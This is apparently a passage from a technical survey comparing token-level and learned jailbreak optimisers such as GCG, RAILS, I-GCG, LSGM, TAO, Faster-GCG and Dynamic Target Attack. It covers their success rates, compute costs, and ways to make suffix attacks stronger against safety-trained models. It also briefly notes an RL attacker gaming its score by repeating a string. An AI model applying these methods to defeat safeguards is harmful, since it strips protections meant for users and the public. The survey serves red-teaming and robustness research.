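Nearly all of the improvement comes from the final selection, and the new loss adds about three points. The gap between RAILS at 80% and GCG at 45% is therefore weak evidence about which search is better, because RAILS tested 100 suffixes on the model before choosing, while GCG got one attempt. GCG also passes through thousands of candidates and would probably gain from the same selection, but Nurlanov and colleagues did not test this. The fair comparison of the searches is 42% against 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

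Searching without gradients also makes it easier to attack several models at once. GCG can add up gradients only from models that share a tokeniser, whereas a random search can convert each candidate suffix to text, which each model then tokenises itself. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on groups of open models and tried them on older closed ones. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 alone succeeded on 32% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding Vicuna, which shares Llama 2's tokeniser, raised this to 34%, while adding Qwen instead, which uses a different tokeniser, raised it to 46%. They credit the mix of tokenisers, but Vicuna is a version of Llama 2, so the gain from Qwen may come from having a less similar model in the group. The percentages correspond to a total of about 41 requests, so the rise from 32% to 46% is a gain of six requests.

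### How much the gradient adds

In the cleanest test of the gradient's value, Sitawarin and colleagues removed it from GCG++ and drew candidates at random. After 1,000 steps on Llama 2, the random version had produced the exact target for 78% of the 50 requests, compared with 94% for the version with gradients. The two versions used nearly equal compute, since the gradient takes less than 1% of the computation. The difference is eight requests, slightly more than chance would normally produce.

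Their comparison, in which the random version beat the original GCG, is misleading because GCG did not have the corrected target format for Llama 2. With the same format, GCG reaches 76%, about level with random candidates.

Results were similar on newer models in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark. RAL's average rank was about 5, close to GCG's and the best of any method that needs no gradients. PAL, the method most similar to RAL, ranked about two places higher. That gap is significant at the published threshold, but not at the stricter one that counts runs differing only in random seed as a single case.

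The gradient could still be useful even though RAL ties with GCG. Under the same FLOP budget, RAL can take about 16 times as many steps because it tests 32 candidates per step and GCG tests 512. If small batches are more efficient, the extra steps may make up for the missing gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the batch size of RAL and PAL on Llama 2 and found no significant effect. This counts against the explanation, although with 50 requests they could have missed a moderate effect. RAILS also matched GCG with batches twice as large as GCG's, which is further evidence against it.

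The gap is larger when the attacker can query the model only 25,000 times. On Llama 2, PAL obtained harmful answers for 48% of requests and RAL for 26%. But PAL had other advantages besides the gradient. It started from a suffix already optimised on the proxy model, and it used the proxy's loss to discard three quarters of its candidates before querying the target.

For ordinary jailbreak targets, the gradient gives a modest advantage at equal compute, so withholding gradients is weak protection for a model whose token probabilities are still available. Ben-Tov and Sharif demonstrated this outside jailbreaking by using random search on an OpenAI embedding model that they could access only through its API. They added ten optimised passages to a collection of 8 million, and at least one appeared in the top ten results for most held-out queries.

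### Why random search fails on random targets

On *Claudini*'s random targets, the methods without gradients did far worse than GCG. The table gives the average loss per target token and includes BEAST because it also computes no gradients.

| Model | GCG | Random search | RAILS | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 12.03 | 12.71 | 12.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 9.82 | 11.11 | 11.34 |
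| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 17.45 | 17.37 | 17.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 12.74 | 13.34 | 14.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 9.62 | 10.52 | 10.94 |
| Average | 4.43 | 12.33 | 13.01 | 13.58 |

A loss of 13.01 corresponds to a typical probability of one in 450,000 for each target token. All three averages are worse than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, so these searches had made very little progress. The RAILS result is the most puzzling, because the method's random swaps had matched GCG on Llama 2 in Nurlanov and colleagues' own test.

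Unused budget does not explain the gap, because *Claudini* restarted BEAST until its budget ran out, and random search and RAILS can run for as long as the budget allows. Suffix length probably explains little of it either. *Claudini* allowed 15 tokens, only slightly fewer than the 20 allowed in the tests where random swaps matched GCG. Longer suffixes help RAILS, which succeeded most often on Llama 2 with 40 to 60 tokens, but GCG made good progress with the same 15 tokens.

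Differences in implementation may have made some of the scores worse. *Claudini* removed random search's template, its prepared starting texts and its loss on the first token alone. RAILS, according to the paper, had nothing specific to jailbreaking to remove. If RAILS kept its own loss, it was at a disadvantage, because that loss gives the first target token ten times the weight of each of the others until it is right, while the benchmark weights all ten equally. But random search did about as badly with the ordinary loss. The two other gradient-free methods in the study, a genetic algorithm and a form of hill climbing, also did poorly, averaging 10.51 and 15.73, so a fault in one implementation would not explain all four results.

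The targets are a better explanation. The value of a gradient depends on how rare useful swaps are. Suppose a step tests 512 candidates, and useful swaps are 20 times as common in the gradient's shortlist as in the whole vocabulary. The factor of 20 is illustrative, but the pattern is the same for other values.

| Share of all swaps that lower the loss | Chance of finding one at random | Chance with the shortlist |
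|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 64% |

A random search improves at nearly every step when one swap in a hundred helps, so the gradient can add only slightly better choices. If only one swap in ten thousand helps, the random search finds no improvement at most steps.

Useful swaps should be common when the target is the opening of a compliant reply, because the model already gives such text a reasonable probability. Any token that makes compliance more likely also raises the probability of the whole target. In Ciosek and colleagues' experiments, a single random suffix broke Llama 2 on 8% of requests. Nurlanov and colleagues report that RAILS broke Vicuna in an average of only 12 steps.

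A random target offers no such general direction. The most obvious way to make a model produce ten unrelated tokens is to put them in the suffix. A 15-token suffix on Llama 2 has about 480,000 possible single-token swaps, of which only 150 (0.03%) insert a target token. A batch of 512 random candidates would contain at least one of these swaps in about one step in seven. If the gradient placed all ten target tokens on each of GCG's 256-token lists, a batch would contain about 20. How often it does so is unknown, but the gradient filter could be essential for a random target even though it hardly matters in a jailbreak.

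The results for individual models only partly support this account. A larger vocabulary makes useful tokens harder to hit at random, so it should widen the gap between GCG and the random methods. The gap is widest on the two Gemma models, which have the largest vocabularies, where it is about 12 for RAILS. But it is about 7 on both Llama 2 and Llama 3, although Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large. The choice of allowed tokens may also have mattered. Ben-Tov and Sharif barred non-ASCII and special tokens, which removed many unhelpful options from a random draw, while *Claudini* left the search for random targets unrestricted.

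No published test varies only the type of target. Running RAL and GCG on both kinds of target, with the same batch size, suffix length and allowed tokens, would settle the question. If rarity is the cause, gradients should also matter more against models made robust, since fewer swaps would help against them. Evidence that random search is good enough on easy models would then not carry over to the models that most need testing.

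### Models trained to write attacks

All of these optimisers start from scratch on each request. An amortised attack instead trains a language model to write attacks, which spreads the training compute over many requests and lets the model produce a new attack in seconds. Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG, introduced in 2024, on successful suffixes generated by GCG. Other attack models are trained with reinforcement learning. They generate attacks against a target model, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

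Training such a model pays off only if it is used often enough. If the training costs F, each later attack costs c, and a search from scratch costs s, the trained model is cheaper overall after more than

n = F / (s − c)

attacks. As an illustration, suppose the training data come from 1,000 GCG runs at 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations each. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter attacker on 100,000 short examples from those runs takes about as much computation as one more GCG run, so collecting the data is almost the entire cost. Writing 100 suffixes for a new request and testing them all takes roughly a thousandth of a GCG run. The trained model then breaks even after about 1,000 requests, as many as the number of searches that went into training it.

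This assumes that the trained attacker succeeds as often as the search it replaces, and that the target stays the same. If developers retrain the target to resist the attacks, the attacker may need retraining too. Ben-Tov and Sharif say that trained attackers need expensive training and a lot of compute. They see discrete search as having an advantage because it needs no training and can switch to a different objective or model immediately.

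### Twelve broken defences

The strongest evidence for trained attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, using gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers.

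Their reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It proposed a text, received the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, up to five times in a session. The team ran 32 sessions for each request and then updated the attacker with GRPO, an algorithm that makes attempts more likely if they scored better than others at the same task. For several defences, the score included the probability the target model assigned to a chosen text, which is close to the token-forcing loss. The attack therefore had much the same objective as GCG, but it proposed whole passages instead of single-token swaps.

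Their search attack also worked on whole passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts based on their results. A database kept the best attempts of different lengths and styles to keep the search from settling on variations of one idea. For a similar reason, RAILS samples from different stages of its search.

| Kind of defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompts (3 defences) | Search on two, reinforcement learning and gradients on the third | Above 95% in every case |
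| Training on known attacks (3) | Reinforcement learning on two, search on the third | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate detectors (4) | Search | Above 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | Reinforcement learning on one, search on the other | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task; 95% success when the attack used knowledge of the defence |

More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and between them they beat every challenge. On a selection of these cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the participants as a group. The comparison favours the humans because a case counts as broken if any one of them broke it.

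Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. They are experienced attackers, but their experiments hardly test this judgement. For each of 12 defences, they chose the attack they expected to work best, and they ran GCG on only one, RPO, which adds an optimised prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. *Claudini* later found that the best published token-level optimiser, after tuning, reached 82% on Meta SecAlign, another of the 12. However, *Claudini* tested whether attacks could make the model output one word, which is easier than the tool-using tasks Nasr and colleagues used.

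Their results show that surviving GCG is poor evidence of robustness. Several of the defences that had passed tests with generic optimisers failed against attacks that relied on the meaning of the text. A search that swaps one token at a time is unlikely to assemble a persuasive paragraph, because most of the intermediate edits would not lower the loss.

The experiments provide little evidence about efficiency. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on compute because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They do not report how much computation the training took, or how well a trained attacker performs on new requests without further training. Their attacker also learned ways to raise its score without succeeding. Against one defence, it repeated a string many times, which makes a language model more likely to echo it. Because of this, the team checked all successful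 attacks by hand.

### The limits of what a model would write

An attack written by a language model can contain only what that model is likely to write. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that this inherently limits such attacks, since a real attacker can use any tokens. In their comparison on Llama 2, TAP, which prompts one model to attack another, succeeded on 4% of requests, far fewer than PAL or even RAL. These results are from 2024, when TAP normally used the weak Vicuna-13B as its attacker. Nasr and colleagues' results with a much stronger model suggest that attacks written by language models are now much less limited.

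The argument applies less strongly to models trained to attack than to models that are only prompted to. Training changes what a model is likely to write, and an attacker trained on GCG's suffixes can learn to produce garbled text that no ordinary model would. But reinforcement learning can only reward attacks that the attacker sometimes writes by itself, so it has to start from those. In Nasr and colleagues' run against a defence called Data Sentinel, the score stayed low until the attacker came across a few texts that partly worked, and then rose quickly.

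Token-level search has no such dependence, because it can place any token at any position from the first step. This makes it useful for finding weaknesses that a language model would be unlikely to probe, while trained attackers are better at finding weaknesses that depend on meaning. How the two compare at equal compute is unknown. Nasr and colleagues ran both on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, and did not report how much compute either attack used.

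## Changes that make coordinate search cheaper or stronger

Most token-level optimisers published since 2023 keep GCG's loop and change one part of it. Some check candidates with less compute, and some rank swaps more accurately. Others change several tokens per step, divide the budget between several runs, or start from an easier problem. The largest published gain is the same success as GCG with an eighth of the evaluations, but under an equal FLOP budget, most of these methods improve on GCG only moderately.

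### Checking fewer candidates

The simplest way to reduce GCG's compute is to test fewer candidates per step. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cut the batch from 512 candidates to 20 and the shortlist from 256 tokens per position to 4. On Llama-2-7B, the time per suffix fell from 85 minutes to 3, while the share of suffixes that produced the exact target fell from 60% to 54%. That share fell more on other models, from 58% to 37% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 95% to 73% on Mistral.

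Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, found a similar trade-off on Llama-2-7B. With 64 candidates per step, GCG took 7 minutes instead of 49, and its average jailbreak score was 58.2% instead of 65.5%. A new method that tests 64 candidates per step therefore needs about an eighth of the computation of default GCG, even without its new ideas.

Probe sampling, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the large batch but uses a small "draft" model for most of the checking. The draft model computes the loss of every candidate, and the target model computes it for a small random sample. The more closely the two models' losses agree on that sample, the fewer of the draft model's lowest-loss candidates the target model then checks. With a draft model 14 times smaller than the target, screening a batch of 512 candidates takes as much computation as about 37 passes through the target model. If the target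 model checks 64 of those candidates, the whole step takes about 104 passes instead of 515.

The draft model may rank the best candidate too low for the target model to test it. In the *Faster-GCG* experiments, probe sampling with 512 candidates cut the time on Llama 2 from 49 minutes to 12, but the final loss rose from 0.247 to 0.421. Plain GCG with 64 candidates was faster and reached a lower loss than probe sampling, 0.350 in 7 minutes.

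That test gave every method 500 steps, so probe sampling could not use the time it saved to search further. *Claudini* allowed it to do so, and its average loss there was 4.10, compared with 4.43 for GCG. It did better than GCG on four of the five models.

PAL's proxy model does similar screening in attacks on closed models. Screening cannot explain why PAL ranked first in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, because the target there was its own proxy, so screening a candidate would take at least as much compute as scoring it. The remaining possible reasons are PAL's smaller batch and its sampling changes.

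### Ranking swaps more accurately

GCG needs large batches because its first-order estimate ranks tokens poorly. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) tested every token in the vocabulary at 80 suffix positions and compared the true ranking with the gradient's, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. Random rankings scored about 0.50, and the gradient's scored between 0.503 and 0.517, depending on the model. The score usually exceeds 0.90 for attacks on images. *Faster-GCG* reports an agreement of 0.044 (1 would be perfect) between predicted and actual changes in loss for the tokens GCG shortlists.

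Part of the error is the estimate's bias towards distant tokens. Suppose each embedding is a pair of numbers (u, v), with sea at (0, 0), plum at (2, 0.5) and moss at (3, 4), and the loss at one suffix position is

L = 0.1 + 0.2[(u − 2)² + v²]

The current token is sea, with a loss of 0.9. The gradient there is (−0.8, 0), so the loss falls fastest in the direction of larger u.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Distance | Cosine with the downhill direction | Exact loss |
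|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea to moss | −2.4 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Sea to plum | −1.6 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

GCG's estimate ranks moss first, although that swap almost quadruples the loss. Moss gets a better estimate than plum only because it is farther from the current token in embedding space, even though plum lies almost directly along the negative gradient.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, correct for this by considering direction before distance. For each position, their method keeps the 256 tokens with the highest cosine

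C = −g·(E(b) − E(a)) / (‖g‖ ‖E(b) − E(a)‖)

where g is the gradient, a the current token and b its replacement. It then samples from those tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(s/0.5), where s = −g·(E(b) − E(a)) is the predicted fall in loss. Distance still counts, but only among tokens that lie in roughly the right direction.

On Llama 2, this scoring raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Sampling by predicted fall without the direction filter left the rate at 55%, so the filter produced the gain. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of five, which suggests a test on 20 requests, in which case the gain was two requests. The full attack reached 100%, but the rest of that improvement came from a new loss that penalises refusals. *Claudini* removed that loss and still found an average of 3.26 for TAO, well below GCG's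 4.43. This is better evidence for the scoring rule than the attack's success rate.

LSGM, by Li and colleagues, corrects the gradient itself. A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds the output of a module R to its own input z, giving z + R(z). The gradient therefore flows back through a block by two routes. One is the skip connection, which simply copies the input forward, and the other is the module. If z were a single number, the gradient at the input would be

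(gradient at the output) × (1 + γR′(z))

with γ equal to 1. LSGM sets γ to 0.5. The factors multiply from block to block, so a route that passes through three modules counts for only an eighth of its normal weight.

The result is no longer the true gradient, but the true gradient describes only very small changes, and a token swap is a large one. Li and colleagues took the idea from image attacks, where the same rescaling helps an attack computed on one model work on another. They found that in most blocks of Llama 2, the gradients through the skip connection and the module pointed in partly opposite directions and so weakened each other. They also replaced the signal in each route with the signal from a slightly different suffix, and the loss changed much more when they replaced it in the skip connection. Weakening the modules' gradients therefore keeps more of the useful signal. When they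 weakened the skip connection's gradient instead, the attack never succeeded.

With 20 candidates per step, LSGM increased the number of requests for which Llama 2 produced the exact target text from 54 to 72 out of 100. A second change, LILA, replaces the gradient at one point inside the model with the direction in which the search has already moved the activations there. Using both changes raised the number to 87.

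According to the paper, the combination takes only 4% of default GCG's time. That saving comes from the small batch, since plain GCG with 20 candidates also took 3 minutes. But the rise from 54% to 87% is a real gain at equal time, and is not due to an easier target or a more lenient judge.

*Claudini* confirms part of this result. Among the published methods at their default settings, LSGM had the lowest average loss, 3.23, compared with 4.92 for LILA alone. The study calls LSGM and LILA I-GCG, which is also the name of an unrelated method by Jia and colleagues.

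MAC, by Zhang and Wei, makes a smaller change. It ranks tokens by a running average of the gradients:

m ← μm + (1 − μ)g

With the default μ of 0.4, the current gradient has a weight of 60% and the previous one 24%, so the average mostly reflects these two steps. Averaging favours tokens that looked useful for several successive suffixes and needs no extra model evaluations.

Xu and colleagues found that MAC succeeded on 56% of requests with Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG. The equal-compute results are better for MAC. Its average loss in *Claudini* was 3.85, and tuning lowered it to 2.74. MAC ranked above GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant.

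### Changing several tokens at once

GCG tests hundreds of swaps at each step and keeps only one, even when several others would also have lowered the loss. Jia and colleagues' I-GCG ranks the single swaps by their exact loss, then applies the best two together, the best three, and so on, and evaluates each merged suffix. Evaluating seven merged suffixes adds little more than 1% to the computation in a step with 512 candidates.

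The extra evaluations are necessary because swaps that each lower the loss can cancel out when combined. In the earlier example, where the two embeddings had to add up to 7, changing either token of "plum plum" to "moss" lowered the loss from 4.6 to 0.1, but changing both brought it back to 4.6. Comparing the merged suffixes with the best single swap avoids choosing a merged suffix with a higher loss.

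I-GCG also changes the target text and the starting point. It first spends 1,000 steps on an easy request, then starts the search for every other request from the resulting suffix. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Llama 2, I-GCG succeeded on 100% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG. When they gave it a fixed starting suffix, its success rate fell to 68%, even though they raised the limit for each search from 500 steps to 1,000. Much of its advantage therefore came from the starting point.

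I-GCG's advantage may also be specific to Llama 2. *Faster-GCG* ran I-GCG and GCG for 500 steps with 64 candidates each on five models. I-GCG had a jailbreak score of 89.6% on Llama 2, against 58.2% for GCG, but did worse than GCG on the four newer models. On Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, I-GCG scored 58.2% and GCG scored 77.9%. *Claudini* tested the multi-token update separately, under the name MC-GCG, and found a modest improvement, with an average loss of 3.88.

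### Dividing the budget between several runs

The result of a single GCG run depends heavily on chance. When Li and colleagues ran GCG ten times on Llama 2, each time searching for one suffix that works on many requests, the success rate on new requests ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. Starting several short runs and continuing the best ones should therefore work better than using the whole budget on one.

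BOSS, which Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Breadth Beats Depth*, splits the search for a suffix meant to work on many requests into short runs. Instead of one run of 500 steps, it makes ten runs of 30 steps and continues the best four for 50 more steps each, for the same total. It then picks the final suffix from all 14 results.

For each suffix, BOSS counts how many of the 20 training requests have a loss below a threshold, then sets aside suffixes that fall well short of the best count. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss over all the requests and the average over the hardest half. It doesn't rank by average loss alone because a few very easy requests can pull that average down.

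On the 200 test requests, BOSS raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 43.7% to 78.7%. The same suffixes succeeded an average of 69.7% of the time on seven other models, up from 52.5%. Most of the gain depends on how the final suffix is chosen, as it did for RAILS. When BOSS used its new criteria only to decide which runs to continue, and picked the final suffix by average loss, the success rate on Llama 2 was 55.0%.

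Xiao and colleagues also report that BOSS cut the search time from 471 minutes to 195. They credit the staged search, but both versions take 500 steps with 128 candidates each, so the number of model evaluations should be about the same. The saving may come from running several searches in parallel or from differences in the software. The paper also appears unfinished, because the caption of an appendix table with results for a second source model describes the standard deviations as placeholders.

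Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, looks for the problem inside each step. GCG keeps the candidate with the lowest loss now, which may not be the one that leads to the lowest loss later. TACS instead minimises

(current loss) + β × (loss on the first target tokens) − γ × (estimated improvement at the next step)

where β and γ are weights. It estimates the next improvement from the gradient. Because this estimate is rough, a further correction penalises candidates that the full score favours much more than a simpler score without the look-ahead term.

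With 500 steps and 128 candidates on Llama-3-8B, TACS succeeded on 96.0% of requests and GCG on 20.5%. TACS still succeeded on 80.5% without its look-ahead term, so that term accounts for little of the difference. The extra weight on the first target tokens may explain much of the rest.

Xiao's main evidence that GCG is short-sighted is that GCG's loss kept falling after about step 350 while its success rate hardly rose. That would also happen if the loss were a poor measure of jailbreak success. A more direct test would be to continue the search from each candidate at one step and count how often the candidate with the lowest initial loss also finished with the lowest loss.

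TACS and BOSS are not independent evidence, because Xiao is also the first author of *Breadth Beats Depth*. The two papers also report different success rates for the GCG baseline on Llama 2, 43.7% and 30.8%, although both used 500 steps, 128 candidates and 20 training requests. Neither of the two equal-compute benchmarks included TACS or BOSS.

### Starting from an easier model

Functional homotopy makes the problem easier by changing the model's weights. In mathematics, a homotopy is a continuous change from one function to another, and optimisers use it to turn an easy problem gradually into a hard one. Wang and colleagues apply it to jailbreaks in three stages:

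1. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it no longer refuses, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Search for a suffix that works on the most altered checkpoint, which is easy.
3. Use that suffix to start a search on a checkpoint closer to the original, and repeat until the suffix works on the original model.

The search makes random swaps and uses no token gradients. It uses the same series of checkpoints for every request. Wang and colleagues compared it on 200 requests with GCG and with the same random search run on the original model.

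| Method | Llama 2, 500 steps | Llama 2, 1,000 steps | Llama 3, 500 steps | Llama 3, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 28.0% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| Functional homotopy | 86.5% | 99.5% | 46.0% | 76.5% |

Starting with easier problems raised the success rate of plain random search on Llama 2 from 37.5% to 99.5%. Working suffixes therefore existed for almost every request, including most of those where GCG failed. GCG's 63.5% success rate reflects the weakness of its search and is a poor measure of Llama 2's robustness.

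The gradient is useful despite its poor rankings, since GCG beat random swaps in the table whenever both ran for the same number of steps. However, a gradient step took 85% longer than a random one in this implementation. Running GCG for 500 steps takes roughly as long as 1,000 random steps, and in that comparison GCG was well ahead on Llama 2 and slightly behind on Llama 3.

The step counts leave out the fine-tuning, and neither equal-compute benchmark includes the method. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it is mainly useful for testing whether a suffix exists for the unmodified model.

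Wang and colleagues also prove that finding such an input is NP-hard if nothing is known about the model, because a two-layer network can encode any 3-SAT logic problem. An efficient optimiser therefore has to exploit some structure in real models. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attacks on trained models must be slow.

### What remains at equal compute

*Claudini* compares these changes most directly. The table shows average losses on random targets under the same FLOP budget, before and after the team tuned each method's settings.

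| Method | Change to GCG | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSGM | Rescaled gradients | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| TAO | Direction before distance | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| LSGM with LILA | Rescaled and redirected gradients | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | Averaged gradients | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | Several tokens per step | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | Draft model screens candidates | 4.10 | Not tuned |
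| GCG | None | 4.43 | 3.26 |

The methods that improve the gradient do best. LSGM's loss of 3.23 corresponds to a typical probability of 4.0% for each target token, compared with 1.2% for GCG. Small differences in the table mean little, because the loss on a single model typically varies by one or more between targets.

The advantages look small partly because the benchmark measures only the search. Much of I-GCG's published success came from its starting suffix, and much of TAO's came from its loss. BOSS would probably lose part of its advantage in such a test too, because its selection rule is designed for suffixes that must work on many requests.

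Large speed-ups can also bring only modest improvements in attack strength. Raising GCG's batch from 64 to 512 candidates on Llama 2 takes eight times the evaluations, but it lowered the loss only from 0.350 to 0.247 and raised the jailbreak score by about seven points. A method that reaches the same loss eight times faster would therefore gain only about seven points if it used the saved time to test more candidates.

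The methods also differed little on real requests. In the *Faster-GCG* experiments with 64 candidates and 500 steps, the average scores over five models were 64.8% for I-GCG, 65.8% for GCG, 66.7% for TAO and 69.5% for Faster-GCG.

### The conflicting results for Faster-GCG

Faster-GCG has one of the largest published speed-ups, yet it ranked 23rd of 33 in *Claudini*, with an average loss of about 10.8. It makes three changes to GCG:

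- It adds a penalty to each token's estimate, equal to the distance between the two embeddings multiplied by a constant λ. In the example with moss and plum, a λ of 0.5 changes the scores to +0.1 and −0.6, so plum now ranks first.
- It samples the top-ranked tokens much more often than the rest.
- It keeps a record of every suffix it has tested and never tests one twice.

The *Faster-GCG* paper reports an eightfold gain in efficiency, based on the results for Llama 2 below.

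| Method | Candidates per step | Loss | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 0.247 | 65.5% |
| GCG | 64 | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 0.244 | 67.2% |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 0.268 | 66.0% |

The eightfold figure compares Faster-GCG with 64 candidates to GCG with 512. The saving comes from the smaller batch, and Faster-GCG's three changes recover the quality that GCG loses at that batch size. This helps when the budget is small, but the two methods are almost equal when both use 512 candidates.

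None of this explains a loss of 10.8, which is close to what uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. One possible cause is a missing record of tested suffixes. Without that record, Faster-GCG had a higher loss than GCG even in its own paper (0.563 against 0.350).

The record matters so much because the method draws most of its samples from a few tokens. With a shortlist of 32 tokens and the paper's settings, about three quarters of the draws at each position come from the top four. If the search returns to an earlier suffix, it therefore tests almost the same candidates again and can loop. Plain GCG samples its whole shortlist evenly, and only about 6% of its evaluations are repeats.

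The distance penalty could also have had the wrong weight, because its effect depends on the size of the gradient, which changes with how a program computes the loss. For a ten-token target, averaging the loss over the tokens instead of summing it makes the gradient ten times smaller but leaves the penalty unchanged, which affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying λ by ten. In the paper's test, tripling λ lowered the score on Llama 2 from 66.0% to 58.8%, about the same as plain GCG.

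The task may also have contributed, because forcing a random target probably requires particular tokens in the suffix, however far they are from the current ones, and a penalty on distance makes those tokens less likely to be tested. TAO's good result is consistent with this, because TAO's direction filter ignores distance and its sampling then favours larger steps.

*Claudini* lists Faster-GCG among the methods that needed no adaptation, but it does not describe the implementation or give the value of λ. It also cites the 2024 version of the Faster-GCG paper, while the results above come from a revision that tests models released in 2026, so the two algorithms may differ. One could separate these explanations by running the revised paper's released code on *Claudini*'s random targets, with and without the record and with several values of λ.

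## What the search minimises: target text and readability

A better search reaches a low token-forcing loss with less computation, but the attack can still fail because the loss measures how likely the model is to produce one chosen text, not whether it fully answers the request. Some teams have therefore kept the optimiser and changed the target, which in one case doubled the success rate. If a filter screens for garbled text, the suffix must also be readable.

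### Why a fixed opening works, and when it fails

The usual target is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is a poem about the sea". In training text, answers that begin by agreeing seldom turn into refusals, so a model that has produced the opening will usually continue with the answer. The opening is also easy to write in advance because it contains none of the answer.

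Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests for poems, and t is the target opening. The probability that it writes the poem is

P(poem) = P(t) × P(poem after t) + P(other openings) × P(poem after other openings)

The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of P(t). It takes no account of what follows the target, or of what happens when the model opens differently. Here are three invented suffixes:

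| Suffix | P(t) | Poem after t | Poem after other openings | Loss | P(poem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 0% | 0.5 | 3% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 10% | 1.6 | 26% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 50% | 4.6 | 50% |

A search that minimises the loss would choose A, the least useful of the three, because with A the model usually gives the expected opening but then doesn't write the poem. C has the highest loss because the model almost never uses that opening, even though it writes the poem half the time.

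A model can give the target text a high probability and still not comply. In an example from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG raised the probability of the target above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed its reply harmlessly. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports a similar pattern on Gemma-7B, which quickly gave the target a high probability but often refused straight afterwards, though only when the system prompt stressed safety. Some models did the reverse, refusing in their first sentences and then answering.

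This is consistent with Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that ranking optimisers by loss closely matches ranking them by jailbreak success. They gave every optimiser the same targets, so a poor target would have limited them all. Xiao's tests of TACS suggested that the loss can also stop being informative late in a run.

Other proxies can fail in the same way. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) dropped the target text and used GCG to target the "refusal direction" inside Llama 2, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. When they deleted this direction from the activations, the model gave harmful answers to 62% of test requests, according to HarmBench's judge. They then searched for a suffix that would shrink the activations along the direction at every layer and position. With the suffix,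 91% of replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but the judge found only 1% of them harmful.

The 91% figure overstates the attack's effect, because 39% of replies contained no refusal phrase even without a suffix. But the searches ran for only 200 steps and had to find one suffix for many requests, so a longer run might have done better. Plain GCG, run for the same number of steps, scored 76% on the refusal-phrase measure and zero according to the judge.

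### Targets taken from the model's own replies

A target may also be a text that the model would hardly ever write. In an example from *Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the fixed target began with a log-probability of −52.6, or about one in 10²³, and thousands of optimisation steps raised it only to −39.1. A harmful reply sampled from the same model started at −36.7, already above the fixed target's final value, and a few steps raised it to −28.0. These figures are sums over whole texts, so they are comparable only if the texts are of similar length.

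Their method, Dynamic Target Attack (DTA), therefore takes its targets from the model. It runs for up to 20 rounds:

1. Sample 30 replies to the request and current suffix, at a high temperature so that they vary.
2. Have a judge model pick the most harmful reply, and use its first 20 tokens as the target.
3. Take ten gradient steps on the suffix to make that target more likely.

In the poem example, one of the 30 replies might begin "Grey waves fold over the stones". The search then makes this opening more likely, instead of "Sure, here is a poem". If that also makes other poems more likely, the next round has better replies to choose from.

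On five open models, DTA got harmful answers to an average of 82.4% of HarmBench requests, as judged by GPT-4. COLD-Attack is the most informative comparison because it adjusts the suffix with the same kind of continuous relaxation, and it scored 42.4%. Its search finished last of 33 in *Claudini*. GCG, a stronger optimiser, averaged only 34.4% on the same HarmBench test. If the new targets explain DTA's lead over COLD-Attack, a better target can let a weak optimiser beat a stronger one.

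But the ablations cast doubt on that explanation. When DTA draws only one sample per round, the judge has nothing to choose between, and the target is whatever the model wrote, harmful or not. DTA still succeeded on 90% of requests this way in a test on Llama 3, and drawing more samples never raised this above 94%. It also succeeded 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, where the samples barely differ from the model's usual reply.

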